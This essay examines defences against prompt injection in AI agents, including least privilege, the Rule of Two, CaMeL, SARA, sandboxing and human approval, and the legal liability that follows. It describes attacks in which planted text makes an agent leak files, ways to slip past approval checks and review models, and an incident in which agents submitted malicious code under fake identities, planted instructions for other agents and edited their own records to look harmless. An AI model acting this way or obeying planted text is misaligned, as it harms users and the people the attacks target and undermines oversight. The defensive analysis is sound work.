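A tool call does nothing until the harness runs it, so the harness can block it. Training and detectors are meant to keep attackers from deceiving the model, whereas defences in the surrounding software are designed for cases where attackers succeed. Suppose the model in the Alice task follows the planted line and calls the email tool to send the quarterly report to the outsider. Ordinary code can still stop that email if there is a rule that distinguishes it from the email to Alice. Such a rule is hard to find because both calls use the same tool, file and credentials.

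### Least privilege and a check on every call

Under the rule of least privilege, a program has only the permissions its current task needs. The Alice task needs permission to read the company's reports and send mail to Alice, but the usual mailbox token lets the agent email anyone. An operator could give the agent a mail tool that accepts only addresses inside the company. The email to the outsider would then fail regardless of what the model had read. The limit has to be in the tool or the mail server because the model might ignore a limit written only in the agent's instructions.

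Some of the attacks described earlier depended on permissions the agent didn't need, such as the shell access of Cline's bug-sorting agent.

Under a second old principle, complete mediation, a system checks every access at the moment of use. Surapani and colleagues recommend this for tool calls.

Neither principle is enough for a general assistant. Its operator has to set broad permissions because they are set before anyone knows what users will ask for. A mail tool limited to company addresses would block a user who wants to write to a customer, and it wouldn't stop a planted instruction to send the report to a colleague who shouldn't see it. Checking calls one at a time also misses their combined effect. An agent that may read one customer record per call can read all of them in a few thousand calls. After reviewing 89 sources, Surapani and colleagues list "aggregation bounds", which would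 limit such totals, among the main unresolved gaps.

### Two rules for combining permissions

Permissions that are safe separately can be dangerous together. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, gives users a simple test for the risk of data theft. An attacker can steal data through an agent that has all three of these:

- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content
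- a way to communicate externally that could carry the data out

The surrounding software can prevent the theft of private files by taking away any one of three agent abilities: reading the files, reading untrusted web pages, or sending data out. An agent that can't send data may still follow an instruction planted in a web page, but the attacker won't receive the files.

People can easily give an agent private data, untrusted content and a way to send data out without noticing. An inbox contains both private data and untrusted content. Any web request can send data out, even one that loads an image. EchoLeak used an image request to extract data from an assistant that couldn't send email. Willison says vendors have usually fixed such flaws by blocking the way data gets out. They can't do that for a user who connects one company's mail tool to another company's browser, which the Model Context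 Protocol encourages.

The test covers only data theft. An assistant that reads calendar invitations and controls the heating, but can't send data out, passes the test even though an attacker could use an invitation to make it turn on the boiler.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) widens the third property to include such actions. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, Meta advises that an agent should have at most two of these properties in one session:

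- **A:** it processes untrustworthy inputs
- **B:** it has access to sensitive systems or private data
- **C:** it changes state or communicates externally

An agent that needs all three should not act without a person's approval or another reliable check. The Alice agent has all three if outsiders can add text to the reports it reads. Its operator could remove one of them in the following ways.

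| Property removed | How the agent would work | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A, untrustworthy inputs | It reads only files by trusted authors | An attacker takes over a trusted source, as happened with Amazon's Q extension |
| B, sensitive access | It sees only public reports | The attacker gains little, but the agent can't do the user's task |
| C, outside effects | It drafts the email and the user sends it | The user sends a draft without checking the recipient |

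An agent can also change configuration during a session. In Meta's example, it first browses the internet, then loses the ability to communicate before gaining access to internal systems.

The rule is meant to prevent the worst results of prompt injection, and Meta says it doesn't cover an agent's own mistakes or false statements in its replies. The rule also counts properties within a single session and treats a fresh context as a new start, but an agent with a memory may not start fresh. The instructions that HiddenLayer's researchers planted in OpenClaw's files came back in every later session. An agent could therefore read a hostile page on Monday and open private files on Tuesday, and satisfy the rule on both days.

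Neither rule tells Alice's email apart from the outsider's. They only say that an agent in this position shouldn't send either one unsupervised.

### CaMeL: plan first, read later

CaMeL, a system that Google DeepMind researchers published in 2025, does try to tell them apart. It builds on Willison's idea of using two models, one that can use tools and another that reads untrusted text. Willison (2025) explains how it works in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*. Suppose the user asks the agent to send Alice the quarterly report and adds that her address is in the meeting notes.

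1. The privileged model sees the request but none of the files. It writes a short program in a restricted version of Python, which finds the report, opens the notes, extracts Alice's address and sends one email.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program line by line and makes the tool calls.
3. To get the address, the interpreter gives the notes to the quarantined model, which has no tools. That model must return an email address, which the interpreter stores as a variable. The privileged model never sees the notes.
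4. The interpreter labels every value with where it came from and who may read it. Since the address came from the notes, it carries their label.
5. Before each tool call, a policy examines the tool, the arguments and their labels, then allows or denies the call. For example, it might allow an email only to a trusted recipient and otherwise ask the user.

A line in the report asking for a second copy has no effect, because the program sends only one email and the model that wrote the program never read the report. Planted text in the notes is more dangerous because it could make the quarantined model return the attacker's address instead of Alice's. The program, though correct, would then send the report to the attacker. Willison's original design had this flaw, and CaMeL added the labels and policies to fix it.

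Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, an extension of CaMeL, give a precise version of the labels. They rank values by origin:

trusted < user < untrusted < qllm

Text written into the program itself is trusted. Values from the user's request come next, then tool results, then anything the quarantined model extracted. A value computed from several others takes the highest label among them, so a harmless calculation can't wash the label off. A policy on payments can then say:

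AG(call_send_money ⇒ ¬(recipient_tainted ∨ amount_tainted))

AG means "in every state along every path". No possible run of the program may send money if untrusted content influenced the recipient or the amount.

CaMeL checks each call only when the program reaches it, so it has no natural way to express a rule about a whole task, such as that the agent must eventually close every ticket it opens. If a plan lacks a required approval, CaMeL may detect this only after hours of work. CaMeLoT checks the complete plan before anything runs and sends any plan that fails back to the model for repair. Because this check has to allow for every possible number of repetitions in a loop, it can reject safe plans.

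### How well CaMeL works, and what it leaves out

Studies agree that CaMeL stops nearly all attacks in tests. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports this result for AgentDojo. He and colleagues measured an attack success rate of 0%, and *When Tool Outputs Become Commands* reports attack success rates of 0.11% to 0.28% across two models and two benchmarks.

Researchers disagree about how much useful work CaMeL prevents. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* says that agents perform tasks about as well with it as without a defence. He and colleagues found that performance dropped by about 20% and token use rose roughly fivefold. In the tests for *When Tool Outputs Become Commands*, agents completed 16 to 40 percentage points fewer ordinary tasks, though token use at most roughly doubled. Both less favourable results come from researchers presenting a rival defence. The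 choice of model may explain some of the difference, since CaMeL needs a model that can write a correct program without seeing the data. On AgentDojo, CaMeL lowered GPT-4o-mini's score by 31.5 points and Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite's by 15.9.

Even a perfect plan leaves some attacks possible. Planted text can still change what a summary says, so CaMeL would not reliably stop the false Gemini security warning. CaMeL also treats the user's request as legitimate, so it doesn't help when the user is the attacker. People must also write the policies and keep them up to date. If a policy relies on the company directory, an attacker who changes Alice's entry there gets the report. Willison calls CaMeL the first defence he has seen that claims strong guarantees. But he doubts that ordinary users will manage security policies well, because he still struggles with such systems after two decades in the field.

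### When the agent has to read before it can plan

The main objection to strict separation is that an agent can't plan many tasks from the user's request alone. If a user asks an agent to buy a particular lamp, the checkout page may say that customers must log in first. The agent has to follow that instruction to buy the lamp, even though a stranger wrote it. Similarly, a coding agent asked to fix an error can learn what needs fixing only from the error report.

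Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) argue in *AgentDyn* that the usual tests hide this problem. They found that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan as it learns more. A defence can therefore score well by making the agent follow its first plan and ignore everything else. Their benchmark, AgentDyn, has 60 tasks in shopping, GitHub and daily life. Every task requires replanning and includes at least one helpful instruction from a third party. The tasks take 7.1 steps on average, compared with about 3.5 in AgentDojo.

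Li and colleagues compared nine well-known defences on GPT-4o, and none gave acceptable results. Some let too many attacks through. Defences that depend on an initial plan, including CaMeL, lost much of their usefulness. Two detectors brought task completion close to zero because they couldn't tell helpful instructions from malicious ones. Progent, which sets rules for which tools an agent may use, did much worse when there were more tools.

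The objection is strong, but it doesn't rule out planning. CaMeL's programs can contain branches, so a page's content can determine which of the planned actions runs. If a user wants a page sent to Alice when it is in English and to Bob otherwise, the program can include both emails, and an instruction planted in the page can at most cause the wrong one to be sent. Steps that nobody foresaw remain a problem. The planner could allow for them by adding a line to the program that does whatever the page requires, but that would hand control back to whoever wrote the page.

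### SARA: data may fill in a task but not enlarge it

*When Tool Outputs Become Commands* proposes a defence called SARA that lets the agent read everything and plan as it goes. SARA relies on the distinction between action induction and execution authorization, and checks calls just before they reach the real tools. With the planted line in the quarterly report, the run goes like this:

1. SARA turns the user's request into a contract, which lists the permitted effects and whom they may reach. Here it permits sending the quarterly report to Alice.
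2. The agent searches for the report. The result contains the file identifier and the planted line, and the agent receives both unaltered.
3. A separate model call, the Action Probe, reads the result without the user's request. It doesn't judge whether the text is malicious, only whether it calls for an action that the available tools could carry out. The planted line does, so SARA records the outsider's address as a recipient that outside content proposed. From then on, it fully reviews every call with outside effects.
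4. The agent proposes the email to Alice. The contract covers it, the identifier came from a successful search that served the task, and the user named the recipient. SARA allows the call.
5. The agent proposes the email to the outsider. The contract doesn't cover this recipient, and the only support for the address is the planted line. SARA rejects the call and tells the agent why, so that it can continue with the user's task.

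A call under full review has to pass three tests:

Auth(*c*) = Goal(*c*) ∧ Chain(*c*) ∧ Arguments(*c*)

The Goal check tests whether the call stays within the contract. The Chain check tests whether the objects the call uses came from successful earlier steps that SARA had allowed. The Arguments check examines what supports each value in the call.

An attacker might try to make a planted value look legitimate. For example, the planted text could first get the agent to look up the outsider in an address book, so that the address turns up again in a normal search result. SARA keeps the original record even after the second appearance. In tests with GPT-4o-mini, removing this rule raised the attack success rate from 0.06% to 0.65% on AgentDojo and from 0.17% to 0.75% on AgentDyn. Removing the Probe and its records raised the rates to 3.37% and 3.02%.

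The table gives the results for the four main settings, including the researchers' own run of CaMeL. The completion rates are for ordinary tasks with no attack.

| Model and benchmark | Attacks succeeding: no defence | CaMeL | SARA | Tasks completed: no defence | CaMeL | SARA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, AgentDojo | 15.79% | 0.11% | 0.06% | 72.46% | 40.94% | 66.67% |
| GPT-4o-mini, AgentDyn | 16.07% | 0.12% | 0.17% | 65.01% | 25.30% | 56.03% |
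| Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite, AgentDojo | 33.28% | 0.28% | 0.62% | 87.68% | 71.74% | 81.16% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite, AgentDyn | 30.91% | 0.21% | 0.63% | 78.96% | 49.41% | 67.14% |

SARA kept the attack success rate at or below 0.63% and reduced ordinary task completion by 5.8 to 11.8 percentage points. CaMeL was slightly more secure in three of the four settings but prevented far more useful work. SARA roughly doubled the amount of text the models processed. With a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, up to 1.75% of attacks still succeeded.

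The researchers used four published attack wordings with the same goals, such as one that imitates a system message, and adapted none of them to SARA. In tests by He and colleagues, other defences did much worse once attackers could revise their text, so 0.63% is best read as a rate for known attacks.

The Probe is the obvious first target for an attacker. SARA lets calls through by default and turns on full review only after the Probe finds text that calls for an action. An attacker may therefore avoid the three tests by writing text that influences the agent but that the Probe classifies as plain information. The tests also depend on a model's judgement, and according to the paper, SARA gives no formal guarantee.

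### Other ways to keep agents useful

Some defences test whether outside content is causing an agent's proposed action. *AgentSentry* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reruns the agent's next decision with the instructions removed from the outside content, without carrying anything out. If the proposed action changes, the system cleans the suspicious content and lets the agent continue, so an attack doesn't end the user's task. No attack succeeded in the paper's main AgentDojo tests, and agents completed 76.10% of user tasks while under attack. These results are encouraging, but few AgentDojo tasks need replanning, so they do little to address the objection that Li and colleagues raise. The defence by He and colleagues, which uses a similar rerun, reduced ordinary task completion by only about 3% in their tests.

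Gong and Deng's system, PlanGuard, also uses a separate plan but allows some departures from it. An isolated model lists the expected tool calls based on the user's request, and PlanGuard checks the agent's actual calls against that list. Requiring an exact match stopped every attack but also blocked 27% of harmless calls in one group of tests and 38% in the other, sometimes over a difference as small as "lastweek" for "last_week". PlanGuard therefore uses another model to judge whether the difference is harmless when the tool is right and only the arguments differ. This cut the false blocks to 1% and 3%.

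That second check weakens the argument for PlanGuard's security, because the checking model reads the agent's stated reasoning, and the agent has read the planted text. Gong and Deng are right that planted text can't influence the plan, since the planner never sees it, but it could influence the checker through the agent's reasoning. No attack got through in their tests, though they didn't describe any attempt to deceive the checker this way.

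Developers can also accept an agent that does less. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Willison (2025) reports on a paper by 11 researchers from IBM, Google, Microsoft and elsewhere, which proposes designs that make agents safer by preventing them from solving arbitrary tasks. This matters little for a shop's refund assistant, since nobody needs it to write software, but it matters a lot for a coding agent, which people buy because it can handle work they haven't planned.

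### Limiting the damage

Other controls, such as sandboxes, work without determining what the user meant. A sandbox can confine the damage from a deceived coding agent to a copy of one project. It can also reduce interruptions, because the harness can run harmless commands inside it without the user's approval. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites Anthropic's report that sandboxing cut approval requests in Claude Code by 84%.

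A sandbox works only if someone turns it on and sets it up correctly. OpenClaw can run its tool calls in separate containers, but the user has to choose this, and the project's documentation calls it "not a perfect security boundary", according to Sophos, a security company. A sandbox also doesn't prevent misuse of the access it allows. If the Alice agent is allowed to use the mail server, it can send the outsider's email the same way it sends Alice's.

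Short-lived credentials limit what a thief can do later. If the publishing token that Cline left active had expired after an hour, it would have stopped working before someone used it. But expiry doesn't prevent misuse during the task, when an agent may need only a second to do harm with a valid token.

Spending limits are similarly crude. A cap on each transfer would have reduced the theft from Grok's wallet, but it would not have stopped an agent from paying the $3 requested in the fake software library that Zscaler found. To guard against many small payments, an operator needs to limit the total as well as each payment.

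### Asking a person to approve

People can recognise some attacks that software can't. The user knows that only Alice should get the report, so asking the user to approve an email to a stranger ought to stop the attack. Meta's rule and CaMeL both rely on a person to decide cases they can't resolve.

In practice, people approve too many actions. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports involving agents and users' files, and found that weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the action had gone ahead under automatic approval. Some users turn on "YOLO mode", which allows everything, because otherwise they may have to answer hundreds of requests in one session. In 31 reports, the request didn't give users enough information to judge the action. For example, a user who approves `python3 setup.py` sees a routine command but permits whatever code the script contains.

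Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described becoming less careful over time and clicking through familiar requests, sometimes because they were rushed. A long record of approvals may therefore reflect habit more than trust. Refusing a request doesn't always stop the action either, because agents often try another way to do the same thing.

Approval requests work better when software the agent doesn't control shows the person the real recipient and attachment, and when the approval applies only to that exact action. This would guard against an agent that describes an outgoing message as "the report for Alice" while sending it to someone else. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) tested designs of this kind on 97 ordinary AgentDojo tasks. The agent completed all of them, with an average of 0.75 approval requests per task.

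Attackers can still wear people down with repeated approval requests. In the same study, an attacker who could trigger any number of requests always got one approved eventually. Limits on repeated requests reduced the attacker's success rate to between 45% and 60%. The study simulated the approvers, so we can't infer from the exact rates how real people would behave, but small chances of approval add up over many requests, as they do in repeated attacks on models. Asking for approval less often helps only if the system still asks about the actions that matter.

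### What products do now

Commercial agents mostly rely on asking the user for approval or on a model that decides for the user. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) compared five commercial agents with researchers' proposals and found that the products largely lacked permission systems that enforce rules firmly and predictably. The products did better at letting users change permissions over time. Often the only alternative to constant approval requests was an automatic reviewer that users had little or no control over.

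*Let the Agent Do It?* describes how two coding agents, GitHub's Copilot CLI and OpenAI's Codex, let a user approve one action or give broader permission for a session or longer. Willison reports in *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, a running list on his blog, that Anthropic made auto mode the default in Claude Code for its Pro, Max and Team plans in 2026.

Automatic review leaves users fewer requests to approve, but it returns the decision to a model that an attacker may be able to deceive. The Friendly Fire attack got a disguised program past the automatic reviewers of both Claude Code and Codex. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) cites another test in which automated permission systems missed some cases where an agent exceeded its authority after a deliberately ambiguous request. An automatic reviewer may still do better than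 a tired person who approves everything. A sandbox around the agent limits the damage when either is wrong.

Designs such as CaMeL offer little help to people who assemble their own agents from separate tools, because the separation has to be built into the harness. Willison advises those users to avoid the lethal trifecta entirely. For the Alice task, a user could let the agent find the report and write the message, then attach the file and enter Alice's address by hand.

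## In what sense does the AI take part in the attack, and who is responsible?

If no software stops the second email in the Alice task, several parties have contributed to the leak. The outsider planted the line, the model proposed the email, and the operator connected a mailbox that could send email to anyone. People describe the AI system in such a case as a tool the attacker used, a deputy that used the user's authority on behalf of the wrong person, or an actor that made choices of its own. Each description suggests different people to blame, so it helps to check each one against what the system contributed.

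### Tool, deputy or actor

A tool adds capacity to somebody else's plan. This description fits a coding agent rented by criminals, such as the group Anthropic calls GTG-1002, whose members picked the targets and approved the attacks. It fits the agent in the Alice task badly, because the outsider never controlled that agent and gained access that an ordinary tool would not provide. The agent could already read the user's files and send mail in the user's name.

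Describing the AI as a deputy explains this access. A deputy doesn't need intelligence, since Hardy's compiler merely wrote to whatever file a customer named. By contrast, the AI assistants that the Nx malware used gave it little access it didn't already have, but they interpreted its vague order to look for secrets.

An agent takes a larger part in an attack when it plans or adapts. In CAISI's ransom test, the planted text set several goals, and the agent had to work out a sequence of calls to achieve them. Agents used by the Russian espionage group GTG-20006 adapted the group's malware to avoid detection. "Actor" is the only term that describes this role, although people still set the goals.

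AI agents can refuse instructions, which also counts against describing them as tools, since a crowbar works equally well for every burglar. Claude Code refused the instruction planted in jqwik, while other agents didn't. But refusal doesn't prove moral judgement, because a spam filter also rejects some messages.

One system can fit several descriptions in the same run. The Alice agent is a deputy in its use of the mailbox and, to a small extent, an actor because it chooses the email's wording. It is more useful to ask how much the attacker left for the system to work out than to ask which description is correct.

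### What "participant" claims

An AI system participates in an attack if it meets two conditions. The first is that it is a cause of the attack, meaning the attack would have gone differently if the model had responded differently to the same input. In the Alice task, for example, the outsider would get no email if the model ignored the planted line and everything else stayed the same. A second condition is needed because the mailbox token is also a cause, and nobody would call a token a participant. This condition is that the system's output determined something the attacker had left open. By that standard, an agent that sends one named file to one given address takes part only slightly, while the assistants that worked out where to look for secrets took part a good deal.

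Neither condition establishes intent. To intend the leak, a system would have to aim at it and have some understanding of what it was. The model may have proposed the second email because the planted line looked like part of the user's task, and a human assistant who made that mistake wouldn't have intended a leak either. Blame usually requires that whoever caused the harm knew or should have known better, and could have acted on that knowledge. Even someone who believes that advanced models have intentions would need more evidence of intent than the fact that a model's output caused the harm.

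### Attacks that nobody ordered

In July 2026, AI agents attacked strangers on the internet although nobody had asked them to. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models, had set them a security challenge on a simulated network. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs with seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs.

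Most of the actions were part of one sustained effort. An agent found a public software project and appears to have wrongly connected it with the challenge, according to passages Willison reproduces from the technical report. The agent submitted malicious code, created false identities to vouch for it, and emailed the project's maintainers under invented names. It also planted instructions for other AI coding agents, one of them in a bug report, much as Cline's attacker did.

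A maintainer rejected the code. A member of the public who was suspicious of the code opened it in an isolated environment, and the agent briefly had access to that environment. Agents in later runs found and reused accounts and materials that an earlier agent had left behind. AISI describes the most serious attempts as unsuccessful and found no resulting real-world harm.

"Actor", in the causal sense, fits the agent best here. "Deputy" doesn't fit, because nobody deceived the agent and it had no authority over the project to misuse, which is why it needed false identities. "Tool" isn't much better, because AISI set the goal but neither chose nor wanted the target or the method.

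How much of this the agents started by themselves is open to dispute. AISI deliberately gave them internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. In some runs, it also mistakenly gave them instructions that made the challenge look impossible to complete within its scope. Out-Law's *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents* reports that nobody had explicitly told the agents what they must not do online. After reading the published prompt, the security writer Bruce Schneier concluded in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* that the models had found loopholes in the rules rather than broken them.

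Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* quotes two researchers who emphasise different points. "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks," says Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute, who thinks that talk of "going rogue" risks obscuring the human decisions involved. Marius Hobbhahn, head of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, stresses that agents from several developers keep using methods their operators hadn't authorised, even though the developers have strong financial reasons to prevent it.

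Mitchell is right that the set-up explains a great deal, but not everything, because some agents behaved this way even when they had the instructions they needed to solve the challenge as intended. The loophole Schneier describes in AISI's rules affects whether the agents disobeyed AISI, but it couldn't give them permission from the maintainers, who had no part in the test.

There is less evidence about intent. AISI can't say when the agent understood that it was acting in the real world or how far it treated the situation as fictional, and it describes the evidence so far as mixed. An agent that believed the maintainers were characters in an exercise might have written them much the same messages. The rate of nine runs in 43 also shouldn't be applied to ordinary use, because the public versions of these models run with their filters on.

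Other developers had similar incidents that summer, with different causes. Scientific American reports that OpenAI's agents escaped containment and then breached the AI platform Hugging Face, and that Meta connected a model to the internet by mistake. Ciaran Martin, the first head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, says the common failure was that nobody was monitoring the tests.

### What a log has to show

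Suppose the user in the Alice task finds the second email among their sent messages. The mail server's record shows the time, the recipient, the attachment and a valid token. The record would look the same if the agent had added a wrong address by mistake, or if the user had asked for the copy and forgotten. To tell these cases apart, investigators need the user's request, all the text the agent had read, where each piece came from, and the calls that followed.

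The log should include the content the agent read as well as the web addresses, because someone may later delete that content, as happened to the message that led to the theft from Grok's wallet. A malicious site can also show an agent a different page from the one an investigator sees. The log should be kept somewhere the agent can't change it. In the AISI incident, when a member of the public challenged the malicious code, the agent edited its earlier activity on GitHub to make it look harmless.

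Finding a planted line in the log still doesn't prove that it caused the action. Investigators can test this by running the agent again from the same point, with the line removed and the real tools disconnected, much as AgentSentry does before it allows a call. One rerun is weak evidence because a model's output varies. If the second email appeared in 18 of 20 reruns with the line and in none of 20 without it, the line was almost certainly the cause. If it appeared about equally often in both sets, the agent probably went wrong without the attacker's help. The agent's account is a poor substitute for these reruns, since the agent didn't mention the second email in its final message to the user.

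AISI's investigation began with an alert about data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. To find out why, the institute used software to search the transcripts of all the runs and had experts read them. It concluded that the agents had been trying to complete their task.

If an instruction that an AISI agent planted had worked on someone else's coding agent, the victim's log would have recorded an ordinary indirect injection, possibly with no sign that another AI system wrote the text. Investigators would have had to combine the victim's records with AISI's to trace the attack to its origin.

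The same difficulty arises when one company's agent passes work to another's. Srinivasan (2026) argues that current liability proposals assume a single agent, and that policymakers should require actions to be traceable across multiple agents before harm occurs and courts have to improvise. Surapani and colleagues want every consequential action to be traceable to a person, limited to what that person delegated, and open to challenge afterwards. They found few documented deployments that reliably meet all three conditions. Keeping full logs also creates a security risk, because the logs contain users' private documents and could be stolen.

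### Who commits the computer crime?

An AI agent can't be a defendant because it has no legal personality. Solicitors Journal's *Who is liable when agentic AI causes loss* explains that the law therefore has to attribute the agent's acts to a person or company. The main US statute against hacking, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), punishes whoever "intentionally accesses a computer without authorization". In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, had to decide who accesses the computer when an agent is involved.

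The AI company Perplexity makes a browser with an assistant that can shop for the user. Amazon told Perplexity that its AI products weren't authorised to use the Amazon store, then sued, and a lower court ordered Perplexity to keep the assistant out. The Ninth Circuit lifted the order. The law firm Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) explains that the court read "whoever" in the statute to mean a person, considered the assistant a tool "however advanced", and concluded that the user is the one who accesses Amazon with its help. The court relied on the fact that the user's own browser contacted Amazon and Perplexity's servers never did. It didn't decide how the law would apply to a different design, and it said that Amazon could still enforce its terms of service.

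The description of Perplexity's assistant as a tool was accepted in that case, but nobody had deceived the assistant. By the same reasoning, the user in the Alice task would be the one who opened the report, which the user had every right to do. The outsider only supplied a line of text, and a court would have to decide whether that counts as access.

Wu (2026), in *Agentic AI Deserves a Presumption of Authorization*, proposes a test that might work better, which is to ask whose purpose the agent was serving. In agency law, delegated authority extends only as far as the purpose it was given for. Wu designed the test to decide between the user and the AI company, but it also suits planted instructions. The first email served the user's purpose and the second served the outsider's, so the user's authority covered only the first. A deceived user also lacks the intent the statute requires. Wu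 concludes that this intent has to come from a human, and quotes the view that present AI systems "do not have intentions in the way that humans do".

A customer who talks a shop's agent into revealing someone else's records looks like an easier case. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people exceed their authorised access when they obtain information from areas of a computer that are off limits to them, but not when they use information they were allowed to obtain for an improper purpose.

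Other offences may fit planted text better. The CFAA also covers someone who knowingly transmits code or a command and so intentionally damages a computer without authorization, which fits an instruction to delete files better than one to copy them. Under section 1 of the UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990, a person commits an offence by causing a computer to perform any function with intent to gain access they know to be unauthorised, as the outsider in the Alice task seems to do.

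These offences depend on what a person intended or knew. In the AISI incident, no one may have had the required intent or knowledge, since nothing in the institute's account suggests that anyone meant the agents to attack real people. Any claim would fit better under civil law.

### Negligence, contract and defective products

A negligence claim has to show that the defendant owed a duty of care, breached it and caused foreseeable harm. *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, a legal statement by Lavy, Munden and colleagues that the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce published in July 2026, addresses harm that nobody caused deliberately. The statement isn't binding, as the law firm Stevens & Bolton (2026) points out, but it is the fullest guide to how English courts might reason about such cases.

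Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) reports that the statement treats misuse by an outsider differently from an AI system's autonomous acts. It compares misuse to a stabbing, for which the knife's manufacturer generally isn't liable because the criminal made an independent decision. A developer or operator would similarly tend not to be liable for misuse unless the system was obviously dangerous and lacked suitable safeguards, or they should have prevented the misuse and didn't. For autonomous acts, the statement describes it as "highly likely" that the developer, the operator or both would be liable, unless acts of that kind were unforeseeable.

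Who pays could therefore depend on what the log shows, and a company would often prefer it to show that an attacker caused the action. Blaming prompt injection may not do much to help the company avoid liability, though, because the National Cyber Security Centre has publicly warned about it. An operator that lets strangers give text to an agent with shell access, as Cline did, would struggle to argue that it couldn't have prevented the misuse.

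Under a California law known as AB 316, anyone sued over harm allegedly caused by AI they "developed, modified, or used" can't defend themselves by claiming that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The law has applied since January 2026 and is now section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code. Defendants can still dispute causation and foreseeability, and point to the fault of others. An operator sued over the Alice leak could therefore show that an outsider planted the line or that the developer had hidden a weakness. The law doesn't by itself make the operator liable, because the victim still has to prove the claim.

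The California Senate Rules Committee's *AB 316* (2025), an analysis written before the final vote, found no defendant who had won with that defence. It cites a failed attempt by Air Canada, whose chatbot wrongly told a passenger he could claim a bereavement discount after booking. The airline called the chatbot "a separate legal entity", but a Canadian tribunal rejected this and awarded the passenger $812.02. The California Chamber of Commerce and the industry group TechNet worried that the bill might stop defendants from presenting any evidence about an AI system. The exceptions in the final text largely address that concern.

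According to the UK statement, quoted by Freshfields, contracts will generally be the main basis for dividing liability among the companies that supply and use an AI system. An operator with a strong complaint against a developer may still lose if it accepted terms that excluded the claim.

Product liability can make a manufacturer pay for harm caused by a defect without proof of carelessness. In the UK this would rarely help, because the Consumer Protection Act 1987 is likely to cover AI mainly when it's part of a physical product. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive includes AI software and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, as Agent Liability EU's *Who is liable when an AI agent makes a mistake* notes. Under the directive, a third party's contribution to the damage doesn't reduce the manufacturer's liability, and an attacker who exploited the defect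 would count as a third party. But the directive only compensates individuals, for injury, damaged property and lost personal data, so a company whose quarterly report had leaked couldn't claim under it.

Frankfurt Kurnit's *Agentic AI Part II* predicts that US claimants will argue that an agent's design was defective because it lacked guardrails, didn't ask for approval of high-stakes actions, or hadn't been tested against foreseeable misuse. Courts would probably ask whether a safer design was feasible. CaMeL and SARA suggest that safer designs are feasible, but a developer could reply that agents completed fewer ordinary tasks with either one.

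The EU AI Act sets security duties in advance instead of compensating victims. When its rules for high-risk systems take effect, Article 15 will require those systems to resist outsiders who try to change their behaviour by exploiting vulnerabilities. It mentions inputs designed to make a model err, which seem to include planted instructions. Systems that screen job applicants count as high-risk, but an ordinary email assistant or coding agent usually does not. Article 55 requires developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk to secure the models and their physical infrastructure.

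### Operators or developers?

The table applies these rules, roughly, to the parties in the Alice task.

| Party | What it controlled | Likeliest legal consequence | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker | The planted line | Prosecution for computer misuse | Someone has to identify them |
| User | The request and any approval | Lower damages for their own loss, if they were careless | They may have seen nothing wrong |
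| Operator | Permissions, tools and logs | A claim in contract or negligence | It couldn't retrain the model |
| Model developer | Training, warnings and default settings | A claim in contract, or for a defective product | It may not have chosen the permissions |
| Author of the connected tool | What the tool accepts, returns and labels | A claim in contract or negligence | The tool may have worked as documented |

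One party's moral responsibility doesn't reduce another's. The outsider deserves full blame for stealing the report, and the operator can also deserve blame for leaving it exposed. The victim often can't find the attacker, so the argument is usually about which company should have prevented the loss.

The case for placing the duty on operators is that they decide what a deceived agent can do. Only the operator knows that its agent reads strangers' documents and can email anyone, and the operator can remove either ability without understanding how the model works. Similarly, according to the UK statement, careless users and developers of narrow applications are more likely to be liable than developers of general-purpose models.

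Operators can reply that they're being asked to contain a flaw they didn't create and can't repair. In the opinion newsletter *Update 46*, secureagentics complains that AI providers ship a known weakness, disclaim liability in their terms and leave the customer to pay. A small company may also lack the expertise to judge an agent's permissions. Both are good reasons to share the cost, but they don't excuse an operator for granting access that the task never needed.

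One reason to hold developers responsible is that they test how often attacks succeed against their own models, and their customers can't repeat all of those tests. Developers are also the only ones who can train a model to resist attacks, and one improvement protects every customer. A legal duty would give them a reason to publish comparable test results, which some don't do now.

Developers can answer that no known training removes the weakness, and that they can't foresee every mailbox or payment system a customer will connect. Holding developers liable for every successful injection would also be hard with open-weight models, which anyone can modify. These are reasonable arguments for a company that supplies only a model. They are much weaker when the company also sells the harness and sets its defaults, as Anthropic does with Claude Code and OpenAI does with Codex, because it has then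 made many of the choices an operator would normally make.

The developer of a connected tool has a narrower duty, which is to label the text that strangers can write, as Sentry could with its error reports.

It would therefore be sensible to divide the loss according to the choices each party made. In the Alice task, the operator should bear most of the loss if it let the agent email any address when the job only required emailing colleagues. The developer should bear a larger share if it made that access the default or advertised the agent as safe to use on documents from strangers.
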